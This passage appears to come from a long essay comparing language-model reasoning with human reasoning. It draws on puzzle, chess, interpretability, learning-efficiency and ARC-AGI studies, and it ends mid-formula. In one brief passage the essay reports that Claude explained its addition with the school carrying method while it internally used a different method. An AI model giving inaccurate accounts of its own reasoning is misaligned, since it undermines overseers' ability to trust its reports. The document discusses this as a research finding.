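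In his retest, Lawsen asked the models for a short program that would print the Tower of Hanoi solution for 15 disks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 nearly always wrote a correct one, though he ran too few trials to give a precise success rate. This shows that the models knew the method but not that they reasoned, because the puzzle is a standard programming exercise whose solution is all over the web. Shojaee and colleagues make this point when they explain why they didn't allow tools.

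A better explanation for much of the collapse is that small errors compound. If a model used the same method for every tower, got 99.5% of its moves right and never corrected a mistake, it would solve the five-disk tower 86% of the time, the eight-disk tower 28% of the time and the ten-disk tower 0.6% of the time.

Shojaee and colleagues reject a version of this explanation. When they had R1 always choose its most likely token, it still collapsed, and on the Tower of Hanoi it did so one disk earlier than before. But this setting only removes the randomness in a model's choices, so the model can still make mistakes that compound. Their results include stronger evidence against a constant error rate. Claude sometimes got through more than 100 moves with ten disks but fewer than 50 with twelve, so something about the larger puzzle made each move more likely to be wrong.

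The results still show that the reasoning models of early 2025 could not reliably carry out a long procedure, even when they were given the steps, and that they could fail after fewer moves on a short but less familiar puzzle than on a long familiar one. There is less support for the broader claim that the collapse reveals an inherent limit on what thinking longer can achieve. GPT-5, released a few months later, completed more than 2,000 additions in one turn in Sinha's experiment, although adding numbers is easier than keeping track of disks. Nobody in this dispute tested people. Many would probably lose their place while writing out 255 moves without a board, but it would be more surprising if they couldn't follow the rules for four moves of River Crossing.

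### Chess positions nobody has played

Chess makes it easier to estimate how familiar a problem is, because databases record millions of games. *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker, 2026) tested models on 1,500 positions in three equal groups. Each position in the first group had occurred at least 1,000 times in a database of games between strong players. For the second group, the researchers played ten random legal moves for each side and kept only positions missing from the database. For the third, they placed both kings and up to ten other pieces per side at random, which produces positions that are very rare or impossible in real games.

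The models had to name the best move. The simplest measure is how often they named an illegal move, since the rules are the same on every board.

| Illegal moves | Well-known positions | After random moves | Random placement |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-3.5 | 62.8% | 82.4% | 95.8% |
| GPT-4o | 14.4% | 28.0% | 67.6% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 3.0% | 21.0% | 65.0% |
| GPT-5, moderate reasoning | 0% | 0% | 12.4% |
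| Gemini 3 Flash, minimal reasoning | 0.2% | 8.2% | 51.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, no extended thinking | 2.2% | 17.0% | 72.0% |

The GPT rows count moves written as start and target squares, while the other two rows count moves in standard chess notation, so small differences between companies mean little. Claude's last figure is too high because 40% of its answers to random placements hit a length limit. Without those answers, the figure is 54.3%.

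Every model did worse as the positions became stranger, and the quality of the moves declined too. The researchers compared each move with the best one a chess engine could find and measured the difference in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn's value. When the pieces were placed randomly, the GPT models' legal moves were no better than random ones unless the model reasoned first.

Without reasoning, newer models improved much more on well-known positions than on random placements. From GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o, and again from GPT-4o to GPT-5, the average loss fell by about 70% on well-known positions, but by only 9% and then 6% on random placements. Reasoning made a much larger difference on random placements, where it cut GPT-5's loss by 65%. It also cut the loss by 77% on well-known positions and 85% after random moves.

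Pleiss and colleagues conclude that chains of thought mainly amplify memorisation, because each 1,000 tokens of reasoning brought a 22.5% improvement on well-known positions but only 3.8% on random placements. This seems to misread the results. GPT-5 wrote about five times as many tokens on the random placements, so the gain per token would have been smaller there even if the total gain had been equal. The proportional gain from reasoning was largest on positions missing from the database, and reasoning cut illegal moves on the strangest boards from 65% to 12.4%. It's hard to see how a model could do that by recalling games.

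The random placements were also harder for a reason unrelated to familiarity. The player to move was in check in 54% of them, compared with 0.4% of the well-known positions, and a player in check has few legal moves. Positions with a check accounted for between 57% and 97% of each model's illegal moves on random placements. When the researchers excluded these positions, GPT-4o's illegal-move rate still rose from 32.7% after random moves to 51.7% on random placements. Unfamiliarity therefore does have an effect, but it is smaller than the differences in the table.

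The study had no human baseline. Chess players also rely on familiar patterns, so they would probably choose worse moves on a scrambled board. Pleiss and colleagues argue that players would still follow the rules, and cite an experiment in which experts and novices looked for checks on boards that showed letters instead of the usual symbols. The players slowed down, but their error rate stayed below 1%. The comparison isn't quite fair, though, because the models received each position as a line of letters and numbers, not as a board. A person working from that line without drawing a board might well play an illegal move.

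### The same method, more steps

Li and colleagues tested whether models can keep applying a familiar method when a problem takes more steps than usual. Their seven tasks included the coin problem, long multiplication, adding and subtracting a list of numbers, joining the last letters of several words, and working out which folder a user is in after a series of commands. Each task needs the same skill at every length, but accuracy dropped sharply as the problems got longer. On 50 coin flips, Qwen2.5-7B was right 48.3% of the time and Phi-3 51.2%, about the same as guessing.

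Both larger and newer models did better. Three of the models were given problems of the same length on the folder, last-letter and adding tasks. Averaged over those tasks, Qwen2.5 scored 36% with 7 billion parameters and 65% with 14 billion, while the newer Qwen3 scored 86% with only 8 billion. Changes in training thus improved scores more than doubling the model's size did. Li and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning is the likely reason. It can't be the whole reason, because a 7-billion-parameter model that had learned from R1's reasoning averaged 43.6% on the coin, adding and counting tasks, slightly below the ordinary Qwen2.5's 46.5%. Qwen3 still scored only 24.7% when multiplying three-digit by eight-digit numbers.

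Most of the mistakes were of one or two kinds. In the longest coin problems, 78.6% of Qwen2.5's errors came from recalling the wrong person's name, so the model lost its place in the list but still processed flips correctly. Switching off one small part of the network often restored the right answer, which suggests that the network had the correct procedure but something else overrode it. The researchers contrast this fragility with human reasoning but did not test people. People also easily lose their place in a list of fifty names, though they would probably tick them off to avoid this.

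Li and colleagues also had to assume that their longer problems went beyond what the models had practised, since the training data is secret. Valle and Reid (2026), in *Protoreasoning in Tiny Transformers*, avoided this assumption by training their own models from scratch, with only about a million parameters, on strings of correctly nested brackets. In one task the model had to give the opening brackets that lead to the most deeply nested pair, so for ([{}])() the answer is ([{. Some models learned to answer directly. Others also learned to write out steps, each deleting brackets that could not be part of the answer.

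A model trained to answer directly on strings of a single depth was right 99.8% of the time on new strings of that depth and 0% of the time on other depths. It hadn't memorised the answers, since the test strings were new, but what it had learned worked only at the depth it was trained on.

Training on a range of depths changed this. On depths left out of the middle of the range, models that answered directly scored 80.5% and models that wrote steps scored 98.0%. On strings deeper than any in training, the scores fell to 50.9% and 66.7%. On strings shallower than any in training, models that wrote steps scored 21.6%, compared with 39.6% for those that answered directly, because shallow strings need more deletions than the training examples did. Replacing the steps with dots lowered the score on the missing middle depths to 4.3%, so the content of the steps mattered and not just the extra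 computation.

Valle and Reid's bracket experiment is the clearest of the group because they knew exactly what their models were trained on. Written steps helped a great deal on cases that fell between familiar ones, and much less on cases beyond them. These results would fit a model that has learned a procedure over a limited range. The models are far too small to show what scaling does, however, and nobody gave the task to people. Valle and Reid describe the cause of the collapse on Apple's puzzles as still contested.

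### Inferring a hidden rule

*Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models* (Zeng and Wang, 2026) compares models with people. In each round, the player saw one of four nonsense words, such as "baf" or "teq", and chose left or right. A correct choice earned $5 or $25, and a wrong one earned nothing. Occasionally, all the correct choices switched sides without warning.

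A player who treats the four words separately has to relearn each one after a switch, but one who has noticed that they change together needs only one mistake to update all four. If "baf" is suddenly wrong on the left, "teq" must have switched too, so the player can get "teq" right before seeing any evidence about it. Zeng and Wang counted a session as showing inference if the player did better than chance on the first choice after such a mistake.

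People showed inference in a larger share of sessions than the models did. Commercial models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, generally showed it more often than the openly available Llama and Qwen models. Among the open models, the share rose with size (the correlation with the logarithm of the parameter count was 0.83). This is fairly direct evidence that larger models narrow the gap with people, though the commercial models played only 27 sessions and people only 41.

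People also failed in the way the models did. In sessions where they showed no inference, they relearned the words gradually. In sessions that did show inference, people recovered to over 90% accuracy after one mistake, and models to about 80%. Zeng and Wang emphasize how similar these curves look, but they had sorted the sessions by accuracy on the choice after the mistake, so both groups were bound to show a sudden recovery. How often each group made the inference is better evidence.

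### How far it is a matter of degree

"Recall" covers several things that these experiments separate. A model can remember an answer, as it might with a famous chess opening. It can remember a method and apply it to numbers it has never seen, as most people do in long multiplication. Or it can work out for itself that a new rule now applies, as in the game with nonsense words. Models do all three to some extent, which fits Anand and colleagues' conclusion that model reasoning is a family of behaviours, not a single ability.

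In that sense the question is one of degree, and none of the experiments found a clean boundary between remembering and reasoning. Valle and Reid's tiny models went from useless to nearly perfect on an unseen depth when their training became more varied, and GPT-5 went from mostly illegal to mostly legal moves on scrambled boards when it had time to think. In both cases, the models' methods came to work further from familiar examples. People have such limits too, but of these experiments only the hidden-rule game measured them.

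Following a fixed rule is harder to treat as a matter of degree. Someone who knows how a bishop moves knows it on any board, and their occasional illegal moves are slips they can usually spot when they check. A model that plays legally on 88% of strange boards could have the same knowledge but apply it unreliably, or it could have a large collection of patterns that covers 88% of the cases. The score would be the same either way, but the reasons to expect the remaining 12% of failures to disappear would be very different.

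## Does a model work so differently from a person that it cannot catch up?

People who think that language models have only a large collection of patterns, and no real grasp of rules, often conclude that scaling won't bring them level with humans. Set out in steps, their argument is:

1. Language models produce answers by a process unlike human reasoning.
2. Human-level reasoning requires the human process, or something close to it.
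3. Scaling only makes the models' present process work better.
4. Scaling will therefore not bring models to human-level reasoning.

Whether a model is too different from a person to catch up depends on the kind of difference. Models have no bodies, run on chips and learned mostly from text, but what a system is made of and how it learned need not affect which problems it can solve. These differences therefore give little reason to think that human-level reasoning requires a humanlike process. A deeper difference would be, for example, if models went from question to answer without working anything out in between. A system like that probably would fall short of people. Researchers can now partly test whether models work this way by looking inside them.

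The claim that scaling only improves the present process is also doubtful. A transformer's design fixes its number of layers, but training determines what those layers compute. Valle and Reid's small bracket models worked at one depth or at many, depending on their training examples. A larger model with more varied training might likewise learn a better method instead of only refining the old one.

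### Tracing how Claude gets an answer

In 2025 Anthropic published two papers on tracing a computation through a model, one of which applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. The main tool is a diagram called an attribution graph. According to Willison in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, it follows the intermediate steps between a particular prompt and the response. A single unit in the network usually takes part in many unrelated computations, so the researchers first redescribed the activity as patterns that a person can recognise, such as one for Texas. The graph shows how strongly each pattern contributes to later ones.

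In one test, the model had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. It could answer "Austin" because the two cities often appear together in text, or it could first identify the state as Texas. In the graph, the pattern for Dallas activated the pattern for Texas, which combined with "capital" to produce Austin, but there was also a direct link from Dallas to Austin. When the researchers replaced Texas with California inside the model, it answered "Sacramento", so it had used an intermediate step that it never wrote down.

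The model's method for addition looked less human. To add 36 and 59, it used one path to estimate the sum and another to work out that the sum must end in 5, because 6 + 9 does. Together they gave 95. But when the researchers asked how it had got the answer, its explanation was the school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. It had apparently learned to explain addition from people's explanations, and to add from a different kind of training.

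### Silent steps in larger models

Two examples from one small model could be exceptions. At Anthropic, Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for silent steps more systematically, mostly in Claude Sonnet 4.5. They developed a way to list the words that a model's internal activity makes it more likely to say, either at once or later in the text. For each layer, they calculated:

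J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h

Here h is the list of numbers for one token at that layer, and h_final is the list at the last layer, for the same token or a later one. The derivative measures how much h_final changes when h changes slightly. The researchers averaged it over 1,000 passages of text to capture what a pattern generally does rather than its effect in one sentence. Multiplying h by J and then applying the step the model normally uses to choose its next token gives a ranked list of words.

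The lists often contained words that were in neither the prompt nor the answer. For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lists from the middle layers included "spider". When Claude Opus 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, 21, 42 and 49 reached the top of the lists in that order in successive layers.

A word on such a list might be only a by-product of computation elsewhere in the model. To test this, the researchers replaced the pattern for one word with the pattern for another and left the rest of the activity unchanged.

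| Task | Pattern exchanged | Original answer | Answer after the exchange |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legs on the animal that spins webs | Spider for ant | 8 | 6 |
| Capital of France | France for China | Paris | Beijing |
| Famous author in the language of a Spanish passage | Spanish for French | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Continue the Spanish passage | Spanish for French | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
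| Number of characters in a line | Forties for sixties | 46 | 65 |
| Choose where to break the line | Forties for sixties | About the right place | Same place |

Across 50 two-step questions like the one about the spider, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 ranked the expected new answer first in 70% of cases after the exchange, and the smaller Haiku 4.5 did so in 54%. Exchanging the intermediate word took effect in earlier layers than exchanging the answer did, which suggests that the model had identified the animal before it worked out the number of legs. This makes it less likely that the exchange worked only because the pattern for "spider" already contains some of the pattern for "8".

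Sonnet used a different part of its internal activity for the routine tasks that did not change. It still needed to represent Spanish to write it, and the length of the line to break it in the right place. The part that the researchers' method can read, which they call the J-space, accounts for less than a tenth of the variation in the model's activity.

They also suppressed the J-space by removing its ten strongest patterns at every token. When they did this across most of the middle layers, Sonnet's accuracy on two-step questions fell to nearly zero, and it became worse than an unmodified Haiku at analogies, translation and summaries. Yet its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, hardly changed. A model can evidently do well on such an exam with very little of this kind of silent reasoning, which is a good reason not to treat the scores as evidence of it.

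### How much like a brain is this?

The division between routine and flexible work resembles one in global workspace theory, which Bernard Baars proposed in the 1980s. On this theory, specialised systems do most of the human brain's work unconsciously and in parallel. Only a little information enters a shared workspace at a time, where all of these systems can use it, and people can then talk about it and reason with it. The theory is about consciousness, but its account of reasoning can be compared with how a model reasons, whether or not the model experiences anything.

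Dehaene and Naccache, two neuroscientists who helped develop the theory, think the comparison holds up well. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), they and their colleagues suggest that brains and models may have arrived at a common solution for using information flexibly. The J-space developed during training without anyone designing it, and it is already present after pretraining.

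One of the closer parallels between models and people comes from an experiment with ambiguous words. The researchers fed the model mathematical blends of two country names in varying proportions. In the early layers, the model's internal activity changed smoothly with the proportions. From a little over a third of the way through the layers, it settled on one country or the other. Similarly, people tend either to consciously notice a faint image or sound or to miss it, and their brain activity changes sharply between the two cases.

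The evidence for a shared workspace is weaker than the best examples suggest. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, reports that exchanging France for China changes the model's answers about the capital, language, continent and currency all at once. But in the full experiment, which also covered months, animals and numbers, the exchange worked in only 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when the researchers doubled its strength. It worked best for countries and badly for numbers. The model may handle small numbers outside the J-space, which would fit the separate paths for addition in the 2025 study, or the method may fail to find the patterns the model uses for them.

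Anthropic studied its own models and invited the commentators, so an outside check matters. Neel Nanda, who leads a Google DeepMind team that studies the inner workings of language models, reports in one of the commentaries that he reproduced the core results on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model. He is convinced that models have a working memory for intermediate results but is less sure of the finer details, and he offers no strong opinion on the comparison with the brain.

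Nanda had expected something like this, because any calculation with several steps has to keep its intermediate results somewhere. A spreadsheet also stores intermediate results, so the J-space is limited evidence that models reason as people do. It is better evidence against the claim that models go straight from question to answer.

There may also be a difference that the method can't detect. It lists words, so it can find "spider", "legs" and "eight" but not how the model relates them. Dehaene has argued that human thought depends on symbols that people combine according to something like a grammar, which lets them distinguish "the dog bit the man" from "the man bit the dog" and build much more complicated structures. Gurnee and colleagues think it plausible that models organise their concepts in a similar way, but have not measured this.

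Zeng and Wang compared the geometry of representations in models and the human brain. To make the inference in their game with nonsense words, a player has to track which word is on the screen and which of two hidden rules applies. Recordings from the human hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory, suggest that the brain represents the word and the rule along roughly perpendicular directions, so a change of rule shifts the representation in the same way whatever the word. Zeng and Wang found a similar arrangement in open models, mainly in sessions where the models made the inference. When they trained the models' higher layers to adopt this arrangement, the models made the inference 2.7 times as often.

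The geometry is therefore unlikely to be just a side effect. However, Zeng and Wang compared their models with published work on the hippocampus and did not record brain activity from their own players. Keeping the rule separate from the word is also an efficient way to play the game, so two different learners might both do it.

### A fixed number of layers

A transformer passes each token through a fixed number of layers, so it can perform only a limited number of steps in sequence before it has to produce an output. Brain circuits, by contrast, can send activity round in loops for as long as a thought lasts.

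Suppose five coloured cups stand in a row, and a transformer must work out their final order from a list of shuffles, each of which may rearrange all five. One layer could combine the shuffles in pairs, the next could combine those pairs, and so on, so the model doesn't have to work through the list one shuffle at a time. Ten layers could handle about 1,000 shuffles this way, and twenty could handle about a million. But any given model has a fixed number of layers, so some lists will be too long for it to handle this way. Most theorists believe there is no better shortcut, but nobody has proved it.

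Writing out the steps removes this limit. The model can write down the new order after each shuffle, so each pass handles only one shuffle and the number of passes grows with the list. *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!* (Kempt and Lavie, 2026) summarises William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal's general result that transformers that write out a chain of thought can solve everything single-pass transformers can, and more. Anderson cites related work by Feng and colleagues, who found that a transformer with a fixed number of layers needs a chain of thought to solve inherently sequential problems.

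These theorems describe what a transformer could compute with suitable parameters. They don't guarantee that training will find those parameters, or that the model will carry out a long procedure without mistakes, as the Tower of Hanoi experiments showed. But they mean that the limit on a single pass isn't a limit on the whole system. A person who can't multiply two eight-digit numbers in their head can still do it on paper, and a model with the right tools can also write a program and run it.

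In Gurnee's experiments, suppressing the J-space reduced Sonnet's accuracy on school maths problems much less when the model wrote out its working than when it had to answer directly. The written working partly replaced the model's internal memory.

Writing can carry only a little information at a time, though. A result from the last layer can get back to the first layer only as a written token, and if a model has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, each one carries at most about 17 bits. Gurnee and colleagues contrast this with the human workspace, which can hold and develop a thought without putting it into words. The model's reliance on tokens could be a handicap in problems that are hard to describe, such as fitting awkward shapes together. But the model has an advantage in memory, because attention lets it retrieve its earlier internal activity exactly, whereas the contents of human working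 memory fade within seconds.

### Predicting orbits without the law of gravitation

The strongest evidence for a deep difference may be that a model can predict something very well without learning the principle behind it. Keyon Vafa and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer on the paths of planets in simulated solar systems, and it learned to predict where the planets would go next. They then tested whether it had learned the law of gravitation, which gives the force between two bodies as:

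F = G m₁m₂ / r²

F is the force, m₁ and m₂ are the two masses, r is the distance between them, and G is a constant. A model that used this law to predict the orbits should need little further training to predict the forces. Vafa's team gave their model that training and looked for the formula that best described its predictions. The formula didn't resemble Newton's, and it changed when they used a different sample of solar systems. The model had apparently learned shortcuts that worked for orbits but not for forces.

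Vafa's transformer predicted well without having to understand what it was predicting. This is a serious problem for anyone who infers a world model, an internal representation of how a situation works, from good predictions alone. The argument in the 2020 essays on scaling, that a good enough predictor would have to understand what it was predicting, depends on that inference.

The result's implications for large language models are less clear. The transformer in the main experiment was trained only on orbits, not on physics texts, and its original task did not require it to predict forces. People also predicted the planets' motions long before they understood gravity. Ancient astronomers used combinations of circles, and Kepler described the orbits as ellipses in 1609, 78 years before Newton published the law of gravitation. Newton connected the planets with falling objects on Earth, which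 were absent from the transformer's training data. A fairer comparison would use a model with much more varied training and test whether it could find an equally general law that nobody had written down.

Other models trained on narrow data have learned more about what produced the data. Dehaene and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Adam Karvonen of a language model that learned chess only from lists of moves. Karvonen found that the model contained a representation of the whole board and an estimate of the player's strength. Perhaps the difference is that a player's next move depends directly on where the pieces are, while a planet's next position can often be predicted from its recent path.

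Together, the two studies suggest that training produces whatever representation the task rewards, which may or may not be the one a scientist would want. This is an argument for broader training, and it does not support the idea that a transformer cannot learn how things work.

### Does the mechanism show in what models get wrong?

If the way a model works limits its reasoning, researchers should be able to predict particular mistakes from the mechanism and then check whether they persist as models improve. Thomas McCoy and colleagues tried this in *Embers of Autoregression* (2023). They reasoned that a system trained to predict text should do better when the correct answer is a likely piece of text, even on tasks where likelihood ought not to matter.

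One test used a simple cipher that shifts every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. A program that just shifted the letters back would be equally accurate for any message and any shift. But GPT-4 was much more accurate when the decoded message was an ordinary sentence than when it was an improbable string of words. It also did better with a shift of 13, which is common on the internet, than with shifts that people rarely use.

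In 2024 McCoy's team repeated the tests on o1, OpenAI's first model trained to reason before answering. It did far better, especially on uncommon versions of familiar tasks, but it was still more accurate when the right answer was a more probable string of words. The effect of next-token prediction was weaker but still present. Neither model is current, so these results don't show how today's models perform, but the approach was sound and its prediction held for both.

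The chess experiments described earlier found much the same in newer models. GPT-5 became less accurate as positions became less familiar, though reasoning reduced the loss. Gurnee and colleagues offer a clue about the internal mechanism. When they suppressed the J-space while Sonnet was reading ordinary documents, most of its predictions barely changed. Where they did change, the model often produced generic text that was fluent but ignored what it should have worked out from the context, such as the topic of a medical paper or the nationality of a botanist. Suppressing the J-space also affected shift-cipher decoding, which was among the tasks it impaired most.

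So a model seems to have both a pull towards likely text and the ability to work something out, and it can make a mistake when the pull is stronger. On that account, the traces McCoy found show that this pull competes with the model's procedure for decoding, not that the model lacks one. People have a milder version of this problem. Proofreaders miss errors because they see the word they expect, and most people would decode a familiar sentence faster than a nonsensical one because they could guess the ending. But a careful person can still decode nonsense letter by letter, and this part of the gap will have closed when models do so just as reliably.

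### Does reasoning have to be done the human way?

Even if models work very differently from people, that matters to the argument only if human-level reasoning requires a human process. Many people find this plausible because some processes clearly don't count as reasoning. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that stores a sensible reply to every possible conversation. It would talk like an intelligent person, but it would only be looking up its replies.

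Block's machine shows that behaviour doesn't logically guarantee reasoning, but such a machine could not be built in practice. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^100 possible messages of 20 tokens, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. A real system that copes with a wide range of new questions must therefore have methods that each work for many questions. The example gives us a reason to require general methods, but not to require that they be the ones people use.

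Teppo Felin and Matthias Holweg make a more specific case for the human process. As Kempt and Lavie present their argument, models compute relations between inputs and outputs, whereas people have theories about what causes what. A person with a theory can rule out an event as impossible even if it sounds likely. A model only has data, so it can confuse two cases that look alike but have different causes, and it can't make strict deductions.

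The warning about similar-looking cases fits many of the mistakes that models make, but the claim about deduction has not held up well. Many of OpenAI's mathematics manuscripts came with proofs that had passed a computer check. The checker may have rejected many failed attempts, but the model still had to produce the deductions that passed.

Iris van Rooij and colleagues claim to prove that producing human-like cognition by computational means is intractable, meaning that the resources required grow impossibly fast, even under idealised conditions. If they are right, no amount of scaling would be enough. But intractability proofs generally concern the hardest cases in a large class of problems, and they leave open whether a particular case is easy. This proof is also about systems that resemble people, and a system that solved the same problems in its own way might not have to meet that standard.

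Kempt and Lavie, a philosopher and a computer scientist, think people should ask whether a model's reasoning is human-level rather than human-like. In their view, reasoning can be purely behavioural, an ability to solve problems or produce new information by one's own intellectual capacity. By that standard, a model that imitates someone thinking aloud, tests what it has written and corrects itself is reasoning, even if it doesn't understand the subject as a person would. They call this simulated reasoning and count it as one part of what people do when they reason.

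The best argument from those who think models can catch up is that much everyday human reasoning would also fail if we demanded a full causal theory behind every conclusion. Few people reason like Aristotle or Newton. Children learn to reason partly by copying others, and adults often use rules of thumb whose principles they couldn't explain.

Kempt and Lavie also don't explain what makes an intellectual capacity a system's own, so it is hard to say whether a chess computer's capacity would count. And "simulated" is a poor description of some newer models. R1-Zero started from a model trained on a great deal of human reasoning, but further training then reinforced whatever led to correct answers.

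They do not claim that models have caught up. They describe current models' reasoning as brittle and short on common sense, and expect both weaknesses to cause trouble. But these are weaknesses in the models' results, and training might fix them without making the models reason more like people.

### Explaining one's own reasoning

Some might still argue that a reasoner must be able to explain how it reached a conclusion. In 2023 Philip Johnson-Laird and Marco Ragni proposed replacing the Turing test with three kinds of evidence: psychological tests of reasoning, the program's interpretation of its own reasoning, and an examination of its source code. Claude's incorrect account of how it added 36 and 59 would count against it on the second kind of evidence.

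But people would often fail as well. In a 1977 paper, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers who compared identical pairs of stockings and tended to choose the pair on the far right. The shoppers said they chose it for its quality, and hardly anyone thought position had mattered. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their behaviour with a plausible theory instead of observing what went on in their minds. Dehaene and colleagues cite later experiments on choice blindness, in which people fail to notice that the outcome of a choice isn't the one they picked.

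Dehaene and Naccache add that people are better at reporting slow, step-by-step thinking than fast, automatic processes. They suspect that something similar is true of models, though they say it is not yet well documented. This would explain why, in the Anthropic results, Claude misdescribed how it did a quick sum but Sonnet could usually report a concept that the researchers had planted in its J-space. If they are right, a false explanation of a routine answer is weak evidence that a model can't reason.

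The process still matters to anyone who has to rely on the answer. A proof checker can verify a proof regardless of how the model found it. But someone relying on a diagnosis or a business plan may not find out for years whether the reasoning was good, so they have to judge the conclusion partly by how the model reached it. People have much more experience with human mistakes than with those models make. A model that reasons in an unfamiliar way could therefore reach human level in such work well before anyone has good reason to trust it.

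## Can language models learn new things as people do?

A language model that matches a person at a task has usually needed far more practice than the person did. Some researchers think companies can afford the extra training. Others think the difference shows that people have a way of learning that models lack and won't gain from more text.

### How much a child hears

The organisers of the BabyLM Challenge, a contest to train language models on child-sized amounts of text, estimate that a child hears fewer than 100 million words by the age of 13. The language model Chinchilla was trained in 2022 on 1.4 trillion tokens, which is about a trillion words, since a token averages about three quarters of an English word. That is at least 10,000 times as many words as the child hears. Two years later Meta trained Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens, or about 110,000 times as many words as the child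 hears.

The gap in driving is about as large. A learner who averages 30 miles an hour over 50 hours of lessons drives 1,500 miles. Waymo's system has driven about 130,000 times as far. It has also driven billions of simulated miles, according to Transformer.

Both ratios exaggerate how much practice the skill requires. Waymo kept adding miles long after its cars could drive. Developers use trillions of words partly because they want a model to know medicine, tax law and Portuguese, which few 13-year-olds do. In the 2023 BabyLM contest, the best entries trained on at most 100 million words, yet on the contest's language tests they beat some models trained on trillions. This suggests that learning grammar, at least, doesn't require trillions of words.

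### What evolution and the senses could supply

One reply is that children learn from much more than words. LeCun estimates that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. If the optic nerves deliver about 2 megabytes a second, the child has received about 10^14 bytes, compared with roughly 6 × 10^13 bytes in 15 trillion tokens of text. By this count, the child has had no less data than a language model, and LeCun concludes that text alone gives a machine too little to learn from.

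Most of what a child sees hardly changes from one second to the next. Children born blind also learn to talk and reason, usually with modest delays at most, without hearing thousands of times more words than sighted children do. Vision probably explains a good deal about how children learn that cups fall and balls roll, and much less about how they learn language.

The other reply, from Amodei, is that pretraining does part of what evolution did for the brain. The human genome limits how much knowledge evolution could have passed on, since it has about 3 billion letters, each one of four, and so can hold at most 750 megabytes. Chinchilla's 70 billion parameters take up 140 gigabytes at two bytes each, nearly 200 times as much. Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) adds that evolution can only encode things that stay the same for a very long time, and that people share most of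 this inherited knowledge with other primates. Other primates don't learn algebra, so the shared knowledge can't fully explain how people do.

Evolution could instead have produced a better method of learning, which might take very little space, just as the program that trains a language model is tiny compared with the model it produces. Sutskever said in a 2025 interview with Patel that evolution might explain why people see and walk so well, but that people also quickly learn mathematics and programming, which are too recent for evolution to have prepared them for.

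So evolution may explain much of the gap, but the gap may still count against language models. Chollet wants a fair test to allow for innate knowledge, such as the expectation that objects persist, but not for innate learning strategies, because he thinks those strategies are the intelligence he is trying to measure.

### Learning with fixed parameters

A person who learns something at work on Monday still knows it on Tuesday. A language model's parameters normally stay fixed after release, so it starts each conversation with the same parameters no matter how many people have corrected it.

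A language model can still learn within a conversation. If a user defines a new word or explains a company's filing system, attention lets the model draw on that explanation for the rest of the exchange. When the conversation ends, the model loses what it learned unless the software running it saves notes and includes them in the next conversation. Notes work well for facts and instructions, but less well for skills that are hard to put into words, and the model has to find and reread them every time. These limits are why Hendrycks and colleagues could give GPT-5 a zero for storing long-term memories.

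Continuing to train a model on what it encounters can teach it new things, but it can also damage existing skills, because many skills depend on the same parameters. For example, an adjustment that makes the model better at writing contracts can make it worse at chemistry. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting.

Idan Shenfeld and colleagues proposed a way to teach a model new skills with less damage to its existing ones in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026). One copy of the model acts as teacher, with a worked demonstration of the new skill in its prompt. Another copy attempts the task without the demonstration, and training moves its choices towards those the teacher would have made. This disturbs the model's other abilities less than copying an expert's text would, because the training stays close to the model's own way of writing. A single model learned several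 skills in sequence this way without getting worse at the earlier ones. However, the method only works if the model can already learn from a demonstration in its prompt, and a few skills learned in a laboratory are far less than an employee learns over years on the job.

### Chollet's definition

Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system turns its existing knowledge and experience into new skill. If two systems start with similar knowledge and get the same amount of practice on tasks they didn't know about in advance, the one that becomes more skilled is more intelligent. He considers skill alone weak evidence of intelligence, because a developer can produce it by building in knowledge or giving the system unlimited practice. He offers the definition as a useful one for building tests, not as the only correct one.

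His formal version separates an intelligent system from the "skill programs" it produces. For example, a procedure that trains networks to play games is an intelligent system, and the finished network for one game is a skill program. A language model with fixed parameters looks like a skill program that its developers produced. It is more than that only to the extent that it can work out something new from its input, which the three ARC-AGI tests are meant to measure.

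| | ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | ARC-AGI-2 (2025) | ARC-AGI-3 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the solver sees | A few pairs of coloured grids that share a hidden rule, then a new grid | The same, but often with several rules that interact | A game on a 64 × 64 grid, with no instructions or stated goal |
| What the solver does | Produces the matching grid | Produces the matching grid | Presses up to five keys, undoes moves or clicks on cells |
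| How it is scored | Share of puzzles solved | Share of puzzles solved | Number of actions compared with people's |
| Human results | Two testers scored 97% and 98% | 75% of attempts succeeded | At least two of ten testers finished each game |

*ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) introduces a second test because the entries in a 2020 competition had together solved 49% of the hidden ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, mostly by having a computer try huge numbers of possible rules. In the new puzzles, a solver might have to crop a grid to a frame, resize the shapes and fit each one into a hole. People took 2.7 minutes on average, and their occupation and mathematical background made no clear difference to how well they did.

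### How ARC-AGI-3 counts learning

In the ARC-AGI-3 games, a player has to find out what the controls do and what counts as winning. The games use no words, numbers or cultural symbols, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones. The designers required that random play win a level no more than once in 10,000 attempts.

According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), each completed level earns:

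S = min(1.15, h/a)²

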